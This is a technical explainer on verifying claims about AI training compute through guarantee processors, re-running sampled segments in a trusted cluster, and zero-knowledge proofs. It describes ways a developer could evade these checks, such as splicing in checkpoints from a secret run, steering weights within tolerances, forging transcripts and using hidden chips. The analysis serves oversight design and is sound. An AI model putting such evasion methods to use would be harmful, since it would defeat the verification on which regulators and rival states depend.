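Suppose five states oversee the devices and any three can approve an update. The processor hashes the new firmware and checks each signature against the list of five signers, ignoring unknown signers and duplicates. It installs the update once it has three valid signatures. Larger changes could require four signatures, and an approved update could change the list of signers or the number required.

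The choice of k, the number of signers who must approve an update, matters a great deal when the signers are rivals. If the signers are two states, k = 1 would let either one install any update it liked, and k = 2 would let either one block an urgent security fix. With five signers and k = 3, three allies could impose an update on the other two.

Nobody has to force developers to install updates for a certificate like K's, because the attestation shows which version signed the claim and the verifier can refuse an outdated one. Enforcing a changed rule is harder. Petrie and Aarne suggest making chips stop working without a current licence, which would expire and specify a minimum software version. With a three-month licence, a developer could delay a new rule by up to three months.

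### Why rivals need an open design

The developer in an agreement worries that the device contains a hidden channel that leaks the developer's weights, while the verifier worries that it contains a hidden way to produce false claims. If one side, or a company it influences, designed the processor and kept the design secret, the other side would have no good reason to use it. *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025) therefore lists the absence of covert surveillance channels as a requirement. Publishing the design lets both sides look for either kind of flaw. A manufacturer can publish the design of a small guarantee processor without giving away trade secrets, which is much harder with a whole AI chip. Enclosure designs are also harder to publish, because makers commonly rely on secrecy to protect their enclosures.

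Publishing a chip's design doesn't show that the factory followed it. To check, both sides could choose finished chips at random, remove their layers one at a time, scan each layer with an electron microscope and compare the images with the design. This destroys the chips and would normally be slow, since a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest speeding it up by exposing a different layer on each of many copies, at extra expense. Another approach is to put three processors from different manufacturers in each device and accept the answer that most of them give. A single dishonest manufacturer then couldn't falsify a claim, although adding processors gives more parties a chance to sabotage the chip.

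A manufacturer could keep copies of the secret keys or supply a false reference measurement that matched its own malicious firmware. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides produce the reference together, by simulating a correct start-up in an environment that keeps the prover's code private. For the public keys, Petrie and Aarne propose that each party monitoring the factory publish its own table of devices, so outsiders can check whether the tables agree.

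### Prototypes, time and cost

No complete flexHEG device is publicly known. The power-measuring and low-cost prototypes mentioned earlier fall short of the full design. In April 2026, Ansari classed on-chip metering as "requires R&D", a category for mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. *AI Security Priorities*, from July, still lists a tamper-resistant module for an AI chip as a suggested research project. Petrie and Aarne aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks very unlikely.

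According to a 2025 estimate, chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development. This includes one to four years to change all the leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to stop being useful at the frontier. The estimate counts from when manufacturers begin serious work, so if they began in late 2026, the new chips would displace older ones between mid-2030 and late 2034. Ansari cites a separate estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread deployment, or 5.5 to 8 years in total.

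A claim about one model, K, could come sooner, because the developer would need new hardware only for the chips that trained K and would not have to wait for everyone else's old chips to become obsolete. Adding the parts to existing chips could also save time. Petrie and Aarne think deployment could take two to four years if integration is straightforward, but they consider whether it will be the main uncertainty.

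Petrie and Aarne estimate that an independent development effort would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the enclosure, the processor, the workload records and basic automatic checks add up to roughly 40 to 80 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. Known funding has been much smaller than $100 million. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in research grants for flexHEG in 2024, and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for a wider group of hardware mechanisms. Ammann and Dalrymple recommend a dedicated public programme. Petrie and Aarne also guess that buyers would tolerate a price increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% with strong support from senior leaders.

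Demand for better security could fund part of the work. To protect weights from theft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for AI chips that run only signed code and for data that stays encrypted until it is inside the chip. Chips would need the same features to support a compute claim. Developers would have much less commercial reason to pay for the counting program or shared control of updates.

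Regulators could also begin with a weaker method, the performance counters in existing chips. Ansari suggests using these for domestic rules, where companies mostly cooperate, and reserving enclosed guarantee processors for agreements that need more assurance. The counters are the cheapest option but the easiest to manipulate, because chipmakers designed them to find faults and software can reach them through the firmware.

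*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that does not need a processor trusted by both sides. Passive splitters would copy the light in every optical fibre that enters or leaves a data centre, and devices would record hashes of the traffic. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash and have it checked in a separate facility that protects the developer's secrets. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. The hashes do not show how many operations the chips performed, so the facility would have to work out the total from the data the developer hands over.

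## Checking the claim by re-running samples in a trusted cluster

A facility that works out K's total from the developer's records must first check that the records are true. Shavit proposed having a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides accept, re-run parts of the developer's transcript to see whether they produce the recorded weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists partial re-running among the important ways to confirm that a declared workload took place. The 85,000 chips that trained K would not need guarantee processors, because both sides would need to trust only the cluster.

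### What happens inside the cluster

The transcript records the code, settings, data and checkpoints of the run. If the developer used Adam, a common method for adjusting weights, each checkpoint also has to include the running averages from which Adam calculates the next adjustment. A segment is the stretch of training between one checkpoint and the next. The check then has five steps:

1. The developer hashes every part of the transcript and gives the verifier only the hashes, which a hash tree can condense.
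2. The verifier picks the segments to check.
3. The verifier gives the cluster the hashes for those segments, and the developer loads the actual checkpoints, settings and data. The cluster hashes what the developer loaded and confirms that it matches.
4. The cluster starts from the first checkpoint of each segment, repeats the training steps, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.
5. The cluster reports "pass" if all the comparisons succeed and "fail" otherwise. A fail leads to an investigation.

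As in AFTUNE, the verifier should choose which segments to check only after it has all the hashes. Otherwise, the developer could prepare honest records for only those segments. Jin and colleagues add that a developer that can see when checks happen may learn which segments the verifier tends to pick.

The cluster has no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage, so only the verdict leaves it. The verifier can therefore use secret tests without learning much about the model. Shavit suggests that verifiers build up a private collection of these tests, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps some of its methods secret.

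For a claim about K, the first checkpoint must be random weights generated from a recorded seed, and the last must match the model hash in the certificate.

### How many segments to check

Let f be the fraction of segments that are false and n the number that the verifier checks at random. The chance that one check lands on an honest segment is 1 − f. If there are many more segments than checks, the chance that all n checks land on honest segments is about (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of detection is

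P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of segments are false, the probability that 300 random checks find at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This probability hardly depends on the total number of segments. Checking 300 segments repeats 3% of the training if the developer divides the run into 10,000 segments, but only 0.3% if it divides the run into 100,000. Shorter segments therefore reduce the computing needed for checks, but the developer has to keep more checkpoints.

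One false segment can conceal any amount of training, however, so a developer hiding compute doesn't need to falsify 1% of its segments. Suppose a developer secretly trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations and wants a transcript that shows only 8.5 × 10²⁵. It starts a smaller, honest run, swaps in a checkpoint from the secret run near the end, then continues honestly to the finished model. Only the segment containing the swap would fail if the cluster repeated it. If the transcript has 10,000 segments and the cluster checks 300, it has a 3% chance of catching the swap. To have a 95% chance, it would need to check 9,500.

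The verifier therefore needs to test the joins between segments separately. If the transcript records the start and end of each segment separately, the verifier can compare every end with the next start. This takes 9,999 comparisons of short hashes, so the verifier can check every join instead of a sample. If each checkpoint serves as both an end and a start, the swap to another model has to happen inside a segment, and the verifier can look for it by measuring how far the weights moved in each one. Training usually changes weights gradually, so a swap should stand out. Shavit expects that the developer may have to report these distances so that the verifier can decide where to look, and notes that a zero-knowledge proof could confirm them without revealing the weights.

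The developer could respond by spreading the jump over many segments, so that no single movement looks unusual. But if it spreads the jump over 100 of the 10,000 segments, it has falsified 1% of the run, and 300 random checks will probably include at least one of those segments. The distance test therefore makes random checks more effective, because it forces the developer to falsify more segments.

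### Forged transcripts

The method grew out of proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 to settle who owns a model. The owner keeps a transcript of training that a thief would not have, and a verifier re-runs the segments in which the weights changed most. Other researchers soon found ways to forge transcripts that passed this check. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) concludes that such methods lack rigorous guarantees and may suit only low-value tasks.

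Checking compliance with a compute limit is harder than settling who owns a model. A thief has only the finished weights and perhaps the unordered data, and gains nothing from a forgery that takes more compute than training a new model. A developer under a compute limit has the true transcript to work from, and might be willing to use twice the original compute to hide a forbidden run. Shavit therefore describes a protocol by the time J it takes to check a transcript and the time F it takes to forge one. A good protocol has a small J and a very large F. He left finding one with a proof of security as an open problem.

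A developer that already has the weights of a secret model might construct training data that pushes a run that uses little compute towards those weights. Even a complete re-run would not detect this, because every segment would be genuine and the results of the secret training would be contained in the data. Shavit suggests making the developer commit to its data and settings before training begins, when it cannot yet know what weights the run will produce, but this does not help if the secret model already exists. The cluster could also examine a random sample of the data, since data built to reproduce particular weights might look very unlike ordinary text. It is unclear how hard it would be to disguise such data.

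In 2023, Choi and colleagues proposed proof-of-training-data, which avoids most of the re-running. Models tend to perform slightly better on examples they have just been trained on, so the verifier runs each checkpoint on the data that the developer claims to have used just before it and looks for this effect. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) write in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that the method resists several known attacks on proof-of-learning, but works only for supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) and assumes a memorization effect that may not always occur. It might provide another low-compute test for false joins, since a checkpoint from a different run would not show the effect on the declared data. However, a careful developer could produce the effect by briefly training the swapped-in weights on that data.

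### Why honest runs give different weights

Two honest runs with the same code, data and seed can end with different weights. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00 after rounding, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01.

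An AI chip divides each large multiplication among thousands of parallel threads and adds up the partial results. Chip types differ in their number of computing units and amount of fast memory, so they divide the work differently and add the results in a different order. Delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of Nvidia chip, using the same software and seed. Runs on one type could match exactly, but the weights from different types drifted further apart as training continued.

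For this reason, Shavit suggests building a trusted cluster for each type of chip. Even then, a cluster of 1,000 chips would divide the work differently from the 85,000 that trained K. To get identical results, its software would have to combine partial sums in the same order as the larger cluster did.

### Exact matches

Srivastava and colleagues remove the differences by controlling how chips round. The trainer calculates with more digits than the finished model needs and rounds the output of each layer, which erases most of the small discrepancies. But if the trainer's chip gets 2.4999 and the auditor's gets 2.5001, the trainer rounds to 2 and the auditor to 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

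Copying the direction every time would cause new errors. If the trainer gets 2.0001 and rounds down to 2, an auditor that gets 1.9999 and also rounds down would get 1. The trainer therefore logs a direction only when its result is far enough from the rounded value. Otherwise, the auditor rounds to the nearest value.

This produced identical weights for every pairing of the three chip types, in tests on an image model with 23 million parameters and a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, an early language model, with 117 million. The auditor could then compare hashes instead of weights. A trainer could try to influence the result through the rounding log, but it could only choose among models that differ in a few rounding decisions and could not splice in weights from another run.

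The log's size is the main obstacle to using the method on a model like K. For GPT-2, the log took about 18 megabytes per training step, or roughly 35 kilobytes per token. If K had a trillion parameters, the 6 × P × D formula would imply about 14 trillion training tokens. The log would fill about 500 petabytes, even if the larger model needed no more space per token. Almost all of it would go unused, since the auditor needed at most about 25 of the logged directions in an average step. A developer whose chips repeat their own results exactly could instead recreate the log for the chosen segments afterwards. The extra digits also slow down training.

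Arun and colleagues eliminate the need for a log with RepOps, a software library that makes every chip add numbers in the same order. Large multiplications took less than 30% longer than with standard software, but training a Llama model with a billion parameters took about 60% longer. If K's run slowed down as much as the Llama run, it would take 46 days instead of 29.

### Close matches

The verifier can instead accept weights that match only approximately, as proof-of-learning and AFTUNE (Jin et al.) do. Developers can then keep their ordinary software, but the verifier has to decide how much difference to allow. In AFTUNE's tests, the differences grew when the verifier repeated more layers or more steps at once, so longer segments need a wider tolerance.

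Any tolerance for honest errors also leaves room for deliberate ones. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for differentially private training, which limits the influence of each person's data by capping its effect on every adjustment to the model and adding random noise. An untrusted AI chip calculates the adjustments. A protected area of the central processor keeps the official copy of the model and uses a secret random choice at each step to determine whether to repeat the calculation. If it checks each step with probability p and the trainer cheats on M steps, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ. When each step has a one-in-ten chance of being checked, a trainer who cheats on 50 steps has a 99.5% chance of being caught, but one who cheats on a single step has only a 10% chance.

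Ge and colleagues consider a trainer that maintains a second model without the privacy protection and gradually steers the official one towards it. A developer could try the same method to evade a compute limit, by steering a run that uses little compute towards a secretly trained model. If each adjustment stays within the tolerance, no individual check will fail.

Most differences between honest steps and their re-runs were tiny, but a few steps could produce much larger ones. A narrow tolerance would reject honest runs because of those few steps, while a wide one would let a cheat use the full allowance at every step. The protected processor therefore repeats suspicious steps at higher numerical precision, keeps a running total of the small differences it finds, and stops the run if the total exceeds a limit. In the GPT-2 tests, this capped the accepted deviation over the whole run at 9.5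 times the largest adjustment allowed in one step, with at most a 5% chance that a run exceeding the cap would still pass. The calculation relies on the limit that private training places on each adjustment, so ordinary training would need a similar one. Nobody has shown how far deviation within the cap could move a large model towards one trained with more compute.

For agreements between rivals, exact matching therefore seems worth a considerable slowdown. A domestic regulator might reasonably accept matches within a tolerance, especially at first, because developers would then not have to change how they train models.

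| System | How it compares results | Largest language models tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Exact hashes with logged rounding | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 1.2–1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3–1.7 times for the auditor |
| Arun and colleagues | Exact hashes with a fixed order of additions | Llama, 1 billion parameters | About 60% more time |
| Jin and colleagues | Tolerance | Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 11–28% more training time; 30–122 seconds for each check |
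| Ge and colleagues | Tolerance with a running total | GPT-2 Medium and RoBERTa-large | 4.4–14.9% more time when checking one step in ten |

All these models are far smaller than the ones that compute laws are meant to cover. Several tests also involved fine-tuning, which is much shorter than a full training run. Srivastava and colleagues leave distributed training to future work, although every frontier model has to be trained across many machines.

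### Finding the cause of a failed check

A failed check may be due to cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software. Arun and colleagues' dispute procedure could help distinguish these causes. They designed it for customers who give the same job to several computing providers. If the providers return different answers, a referee with little computing power can identify a correct one, as long as at least one provider is honest.

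The same procedure could settle a disagreement between the developer and the cluster. If, for example, they reach different weights at the end of a 100-step segment, each produces a hash after every ten steps, and the referee finds the first pair that differs. Both sides repeat the ten steps leading to that pair, with a hash after each one, to identify the step where they diverged. They then list the hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step. The referee finds the first operation with identical inputs but different outputs and repeats only that one, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

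For a whole training run, storing more checkpoints reduces the training that the parties must repeat in a dispute but takes more storage. With 20 checkpoints at each level, they repeat less than 6% of the training and store a few hundred gigabytes of weights for a model with 8 billion parameters. With 100, they repeat about 1% but store several terabytes.

The result should usually show what caused the failure. A stray memory error would begin with one wrong number, whereas swapping in another model would change nearly all the weights at once. The referee should work inside the cluster, because even one operation can contain some of the developer's weights. The procedure also requires exact reproducibility, because if results only had to match within a tolerance, small differences between honest runs would appear long before the operation that caused the failure.

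### From the transcript to the number of operations

Shavit lists total training compute among the properties a verifier could determine from a verified transcript, but he gives no formula. The code and settings determine the size of every multiplication in a training step, and so the number of operations. The cluster adds these up over all the steps in the transcript, including those it did not repeat, and compares the total with the limit. If K's run consists of 10,000 equal segments, each accounts for 8.5 × 10²¹ operations. Because the program counts operations from the code instead of from the chips' activity, it can also leave out repeated calculations and other work that a law excludes.

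Re-running samples can verify only the compute recorded in the transcript. Repeating a training step gives the same weights whether a person or another model wrote the text, so the re-run does not reveal the compute used to generate synthetic data. The developer would have to record how it generated that data, including any samples it discarded, and the cluster could regenerate some of the samples. Reinforcement learning requires the same records and checks, but the developer cannot commit to its training material in advance.

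An independent record of chip use would help reveal work missing from the transcript. Baker and colleagues suggest that workload certificates could include how much computing was used, for example in chip-hours. K's declared run took about 59 million chip-hours. If the certificates leading to K added up to 300 million, the transcript would probably be missing most of the work. Recordings of data-centre traffic, which Cankaya and colleagues describe as raw evidence for later checks, could also help.

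### Computing, storage and hosting

Repeating 300 of K's 10,000 segments would take 2.55 × 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 1,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would need about six hours for each segment and 74 days for all 300. If K had 100,000 shorter segments instead, repeating 300 of them would take a little over a week.

Storage then becomes the larger problem. Arun and colleagues note that Adam's running averages take up twice as much space as the weights. If K has a trillion parameters and the developer stores every number in four bytes, one checkpoint takes up 12 terabytes and 10,000 take up 120 petabytes. With 100,000 segments, the total would be 1.2 exabytes.

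The developer could hash every checkpoint but store only one in ten. For 10,000 segments, this would reduce storage to 12 petabytes. To recreate the missing starting points for 300 random checks, the developer would need to repeat roughly an eighth of the run on its own chips. Jin and colleagues use a similar method and point out that the recreated weights must match the original hashes exactly, so the developer's own hardware and software must give repeatable results.

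Shavit expects the overhead of checking to grow in proportion to the developer's total compute. He thinks developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one, and warns that the strictest checks may make parties less likely to comply. He therefore suggests looking for less precise tests with lower overhead that could trigger a full re-run when something looks wrong.

A trusted third party could host the cluster. Within one country, this might be a regulator or an approved auditor. As a precedent, Shavit mentions the secure data centres where the US Census Bureau lets researchers work with confidential records. If no third party is acceptable to both sides, the developer and the verifier could run the cluster together. The verifier would need to know that the cluster calculates correctly, and the developer would need to know that it keeps no data and cannot communicate with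 anyone outside. Two rival states could guard 1,000 chips around the clock more easily than 85,000. But complete checkpoints of K would enter the building, so a single security failure could expose the whole model.

Jin et al. and Ge et al. avoid the need for a separate site by running the checks in protected areas of ordinary CPUs. In AFTUNE, these CPUs are in the provider's own data centre, so the weights never leave it. A block of training that contains only some of the model's layers fits in the limited protected memory, and many CPUs can check different blocks at once. However, Jin et al. explicitly exclude attacks on the protected hardware from their analysis, so rival states would probably still need a cluster that they both guard.

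## Proving the claim with zero-knowledge cryptography

A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer keep the weights on its own machines, whereas a trusted cluster has to receive complete checkpoints of K. The developer computes the proof locally and sends it to the verifier, who can check it on a laptop. Neither side has to guard a building or trust the other's chips, because the evidence is mathematical and both sides can read the program that checks it. The drawback is that proving a calculation is correct takes far more computing than doing it.

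A random test can expose a wrong answer with much less work than repeating the computation. Suppose a developer claims that C is the product of two matrices, A and B, each with n rows and n columns. Multiplying them takes about 2n³ operations. In a test called Freivalds' algorithm, the verifier picks a random list of n numbers, r, and checks whether A(Br) equals Cr, which takes only about 6n² operations. When n is 16,384, the multiplication takes more than 5,000 times as many operations as the test, and a wrong C almost never passes. Zero-knowledge proofs rely on similar tests. The developer first commits to the hidden numbers, so it cannot change them after seeing the test, and it masks its answers with extra random numbers so that they reveal nothing except whether the claim is true.

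### A training step as a statement

For each step of training, the developer proves a statement with four parts:

1. The developer knows weights Wₜ that match the published commitment Cₜ.
2. It knows a batch of data that belongs to the committed dataset, at the positions that the agreed random seed selects for this step.
3. Applying the agreed update rule to Wₜ and the batch gives new weights, Wₜ₊₁.
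4. Wₜ₊₁ matches the next commitment, Cₜ₊₁.

For example, a model might have a single weight, w = 3, and predict y as w × x. The batch has one example, x = 2 and y = 10. The model predicts 6, and an update rule with a step size of 0.1 changes the weight to w − 0.1 × (wx − y) × x = 3.8. The verifier learns only that the developer knows numbers that satisfy the equation and match the commitments, not the numbers themselves. For a real model, the proof program breaks the update rule into a vast number of small equations, called constraints. These constraints have to cover the forward pass (the model's prediction), the backward pass (the calculation of how to adjust each weight) and the optimizer, such as Adam, with its running averages.

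The first step ends at C₁ and the second starts there, so valid proofs of both steps show a path from C₀ to C₂. The developer can then replace the two proofs with a single proof that both pass the check. Merging proofs in pairs, known as recursive composition, reduces a million proofs to one in 20 rounds. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimate in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that the final proof would be about 200 kilobytes.

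The update rule fixes the size of every multiplication, and therefore the number of operations in a step. If the public rules allow at most S steps of at most F operations each, the total cannot exceed S × F. Suppose K has a trillion parameters and trains on at most 16 million tokens per step. The 6 × P × D formula gives at most 9.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per step, so a limit of 900,000 steps caps the total at 8.64 × 10²⁵ operations, below 10²⁶.

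Publishing S and F would reveal much about K. The developer could instead keep a running total inside the proof, add each step's operations to it, and reveal only whether the final total is below the limit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design includes a running total but makes it public, so it would need to be changed to hide the total.

### The first proofs of training

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares four earlier systems. Garg and colleagues published the first practical one in 2023, for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. The other three date from 2024. Kaizen and ZKAudit proved training steps for image-recognition networks, and Confidential-DPproof proved that a developer had used differentially private training. A fifth system, VeriLoRA (2026), handles a form of language-model fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small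 added matrices, so the proof covers far fewer updates.

| System | Model | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 10 minutes, plus about an hour for commitments |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per step |
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2 | 3.5 million | 328 seconds per step |
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 hours |
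| VeriLoRA | OPT-13B | 13 billion, nearly all unchanged | About 250 seconds per step |

Several minutes per step is tolerable in a demonstration but adds up over the many steps of a training run. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, estimate that proving VGG-11's training step by step, over 150 passes through the data, would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years. For training in general, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues' estimate that proofs multiply the compute needed by about 500,000. At that rate, the 85,000 chips that trained K in 29 days would need about 40,000 years to prove that training run.

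*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results, with 17 to 31 seconds per fine-tuning step and a proof of the whole run that a laptop can check in under 0.2 seconds. These measurements are not reliable enough to use, because the description of the experiments doesn't name the language model, the GPU or the proof system, and the step counts conflict. One pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, but the paper reports merging 10,000 step proofs for each pass.

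### Proofs about the finished model

Because proving every training step takes so much computation, some researchers instead use a checkpoint proof, which covers only how the finished weights behave. The choice matters for a compute limit because a process proof covers the steps that produced the weights and can therefore include a count of operations.

zkLLMPoT, from October 2026, produces checkpoint proofs. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts the next token, and the developer commits to the weights. Only then does the auditor reveal the test passages, so the developer cannot tune the model to them. The developer runs the model on the passages and proves its score.

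For a passage of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. The proving times are sums of separate timings for the model's main types of calculation on synthetic inputs, not timings of a complete proof for a real model. The developer must also commit to the weights once per model, which takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models and, at the reported rate, about half an hour for the largest.

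The proof is fast because it leaves out the backward pass and the optimizer. For the same reason, the computation it requires doesn't depend on how long the developer trained the model, and the proof contains no evidence about training compute. If K had taken ten times as many operations to reach the same weights, it would get the same score and the proof would still pass. A regulator could easily misunderstand this, because the paper's full title calls the system a "proof of training".

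The method of Tan and colleagues has the same limitation. The developer repeatedly makes small changes to the finished weights and proves how much the model's error on its training data rises. The error should rise less if the model has learned general patterns than if it has memorized examples. For VGG-11, this proof takes 89 minutes, about 1/80,000 of the estimated time for proving the training itself. Tan and colleagues do not assume that the developer followed any particular training procedure. This makes the proof more useful as a test of quality, but it does not show how many operations the training used.

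Unusually good scores might make a regulator suspect that a model was trained with more compute than the developer declared, but better data, better methods or distillation could also explain them. No score can establish an upper limit on the compute used.

### Fixed-point and floating-point numbers

Most proof systems calculate with whole numbers, which add up to the same sum in any order. AI chips use floating-point numbers and round intermediate results, so the order of addition can change the sum. Earlier systems therefore convert a model to fixed-point numbers before proving anything about it. With a scale of 1,000, for example, 3.8 becomes 3,800.

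The proof then covers a slightly different calculation from the one on the chips. This matters little in a checkpoint proof, where rounding barely changes the score. In a process proof, the small differences would accumulate over hundreds of thousands of steps, as they do between honest runs on different types of chip, and the proof would end at weights with a different hash from K's. Training with 8-bit integers from the start would avoid the mismatch, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues know of no frontier model whose developer did this throughout its initial training.

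One proposal is to prove the floating-point calculation itself. The proof program splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, then uses whole-number equations to check that the chip multiplied, added and rounded correctly. The proposal's estimate is about 90 constraints for one multiplication and one addition.

Native arithmetic also rules out Freivalds' algorithm. Computing A(Br) and Cr involves adding numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding, so even an honestly computed product would fail the test. The auditor instead picks 4,605 random entries from each matrix product, and the proof recalculates only those. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 10⁻²⁰.

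### A proposal for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published their design in June 2026. Before training, the developer writes a private specification of one training step, including the model's layers, the number format, the order of additions, the optimizer and the random seeds. The developer publishes a single hash that covers the specification, the dataset and the starting weights.

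During training, the chips hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step, and the developer publishes the roots of the hash trees in a chain. The auditor's devices also hash the traffic between servers. Without this independent record, the developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for training that never took place.

The developer must then produce two types of proof. For the proof of initialisation, the auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the developer runs one complete step on them from the starting weights and proves that the step followed the specification. For the later step proofs, the auditor commits to a random seed before training and reveals it only once the developer's own commitments are final. The seed determines which steps the developer must repeat on its chips. A zero-knowledge virtual machine (software that proves a program ran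 correctly) then compares the results with the published roots.

The method therefore proves only a sample of the steps, so it has the same weakness as re-running samples in a trusted cluster. If the developer swaps in weights from a secret run at a single step, checking 1,000 of K's roughly 885,000 steps at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the swap.

For a compute limit, the design adds cheaper checks:

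- A wider model than declared would give the hash tree of the weights the wrong shape.
- Extra layers would produce extra traffic between servers.
- Extra steps would produce more exchanges on the network than there are entries in the published chain.
- Extra data would include examples from outside the committed dataset. A developer that trained on ten times the declared data would fail at least one of two random checks with 99% probability.

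Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that these checks, together with the proof of initialisation, would cost $15,000 to $25,000. None of them is designed to detect weights being swapped partway through the run. The proof of initialisation also doesn't show that the starting weights were random, so they could come from an earlier model. The paper discusses extensions that would prove where the starting weights came from and cover every step, but presents neither as ready for use.

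Most of the system doesn't exist yet:

| Part of the design | Status |
|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | Measured on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters and eight H100 chips: 1.6–8.2% slower |
| Hashing intermediate results | 1.6–3.3% slower with an early version; 0.5–1.5% expected after optimisation |
| Proving one step of a model with 405 billion parameters | Estimated at 7 hours on 1,024 chips |
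| Proving the backward pass of a language model in native arithmetic | Never demonstrated |
| Matching network traffic to the intermediate results | Unsolved |

The backward pass is the greatest risk, because a fundamental obstacle there would force a redesign. Kaizen proved backward passes for a 10-million-parameter network, but in fixed-point arithmetic. The slowdown was also measured on a fairly easy arrangement of chips. When the chips in a server split each layer between them, the settings that currently give exactly repeatable results cut communication speed by 64–89%, although much of this delay may overlap with other work.

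The design so far covers only dense models trained in one data centre. It leaves out reinforcement learning and "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for specialised chips. That looks optimistic, given that they list 13 open problems.

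Hardware faults could also make honest developers fail. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, which would mean roughly 600 to 6,000 errors over K's 59 million chip-hours. If each error affected a different step, up to about seven of 1,000 sampled steps would contain one. When the developer repeated such a step correctly, the result would not match the published root.

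### Proving cost and training cost

The seven-hour estimate is for Llama 3.1 405B, and the calculation behind it appears to assume a batch of only 2,048 tokens. This allows a direct comparison with training on the same batch:

- **Training:** 6 × 405 billion × 2,048 is about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations. One chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second needs about 12 seconds.
- **Proving:** The proof has 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints. At a million constraints a second, one chip needs 2.6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 300 days.

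Proving the batch therefore takes about two million times as much chip time as training on it, even though the proof recalculates only a sample of the entries in each matrix product. A trusted cluster could re-run the whole batch in 12 seconds. A real training batch is also much larger. If K trains on 16 million tokens per step, each step contains about 7,800 pieces this size, and the auditor would also have to sample among them.

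The plan is affordable only because the developer proves so little of the run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest 10,000 proofs of single operations, 500 of single layers, 100 of six layers in a row and 10 of full steps. At $2 per chip-hour, they estimate that these would cost $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. K's training would cost about $118 million at the same price, so its proofs would add less than 1% even if they cost three times as much. Proving 1,000 full steps of the Llama model, however, would cost about $14 million. These proving costs all depend on an assumed proving speed, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say may be optimistic, and on the number of constraints per multiplication and addition, which could be anywhere from 50 to 150.

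The certificate's hash function also affects how much computation the proof takes. SHA-256 takes about 7,500 constraints for each 64-byte block, so hashing K's two terabytes of weights inside the proof would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁴ constraints, nine times the estimate for a training step. Poseidon, a hash function designed for such proofs, takes about 75 constraints for each basic operation, so the certificate should probably identify K by a Poseidon root.

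### Inputs and hidden chips

If proving every step were practical, it would not matter which chips did the work. The proof would show that the declared training leads from the starting weights to K in fewer than 10²⁶ operations, even if the developer had lied about its data centre. The verifier would still need evidence about the starting weights and the data. A proof could show that the starting weights came from a public random seed, but if another model wrote some of the text, the developer would have to prove that earlier work separately or submit the data to an audit.

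A verifier who checks only a sample of steps also has to assume that the network devices report accurately and cover every link between servers. These devices cannot detect traffic inside a server. A developer could train the model for such a swap on chips the auditor doesn't know about. The developer could also keep that model separate and use it in secret, in which case even a proof of every step of K's training would not reveal it.

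## Showing that no larger model was trained

The certificate for K covers only K, so it remains true even if the developer also trained a much larger model and never mentioned it. A regulator could easily mistake it for proof that the developer has not crossed the limit.

To rule out a larger model, the verifier needs a claim about chips, such as "these devices trained no model above L in this period". The developer has to account for everything the devices did, not only the work that went into one set of weights. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. The verifier estimates how many operations the chips did, or could have done, and subtracts the operations on all the receipts. If too few are left over to train a model above L, it can accept the claim. The receipts have to cover every kind of work, including experiments and answering users, so the calculation would take place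 in a protected environment.

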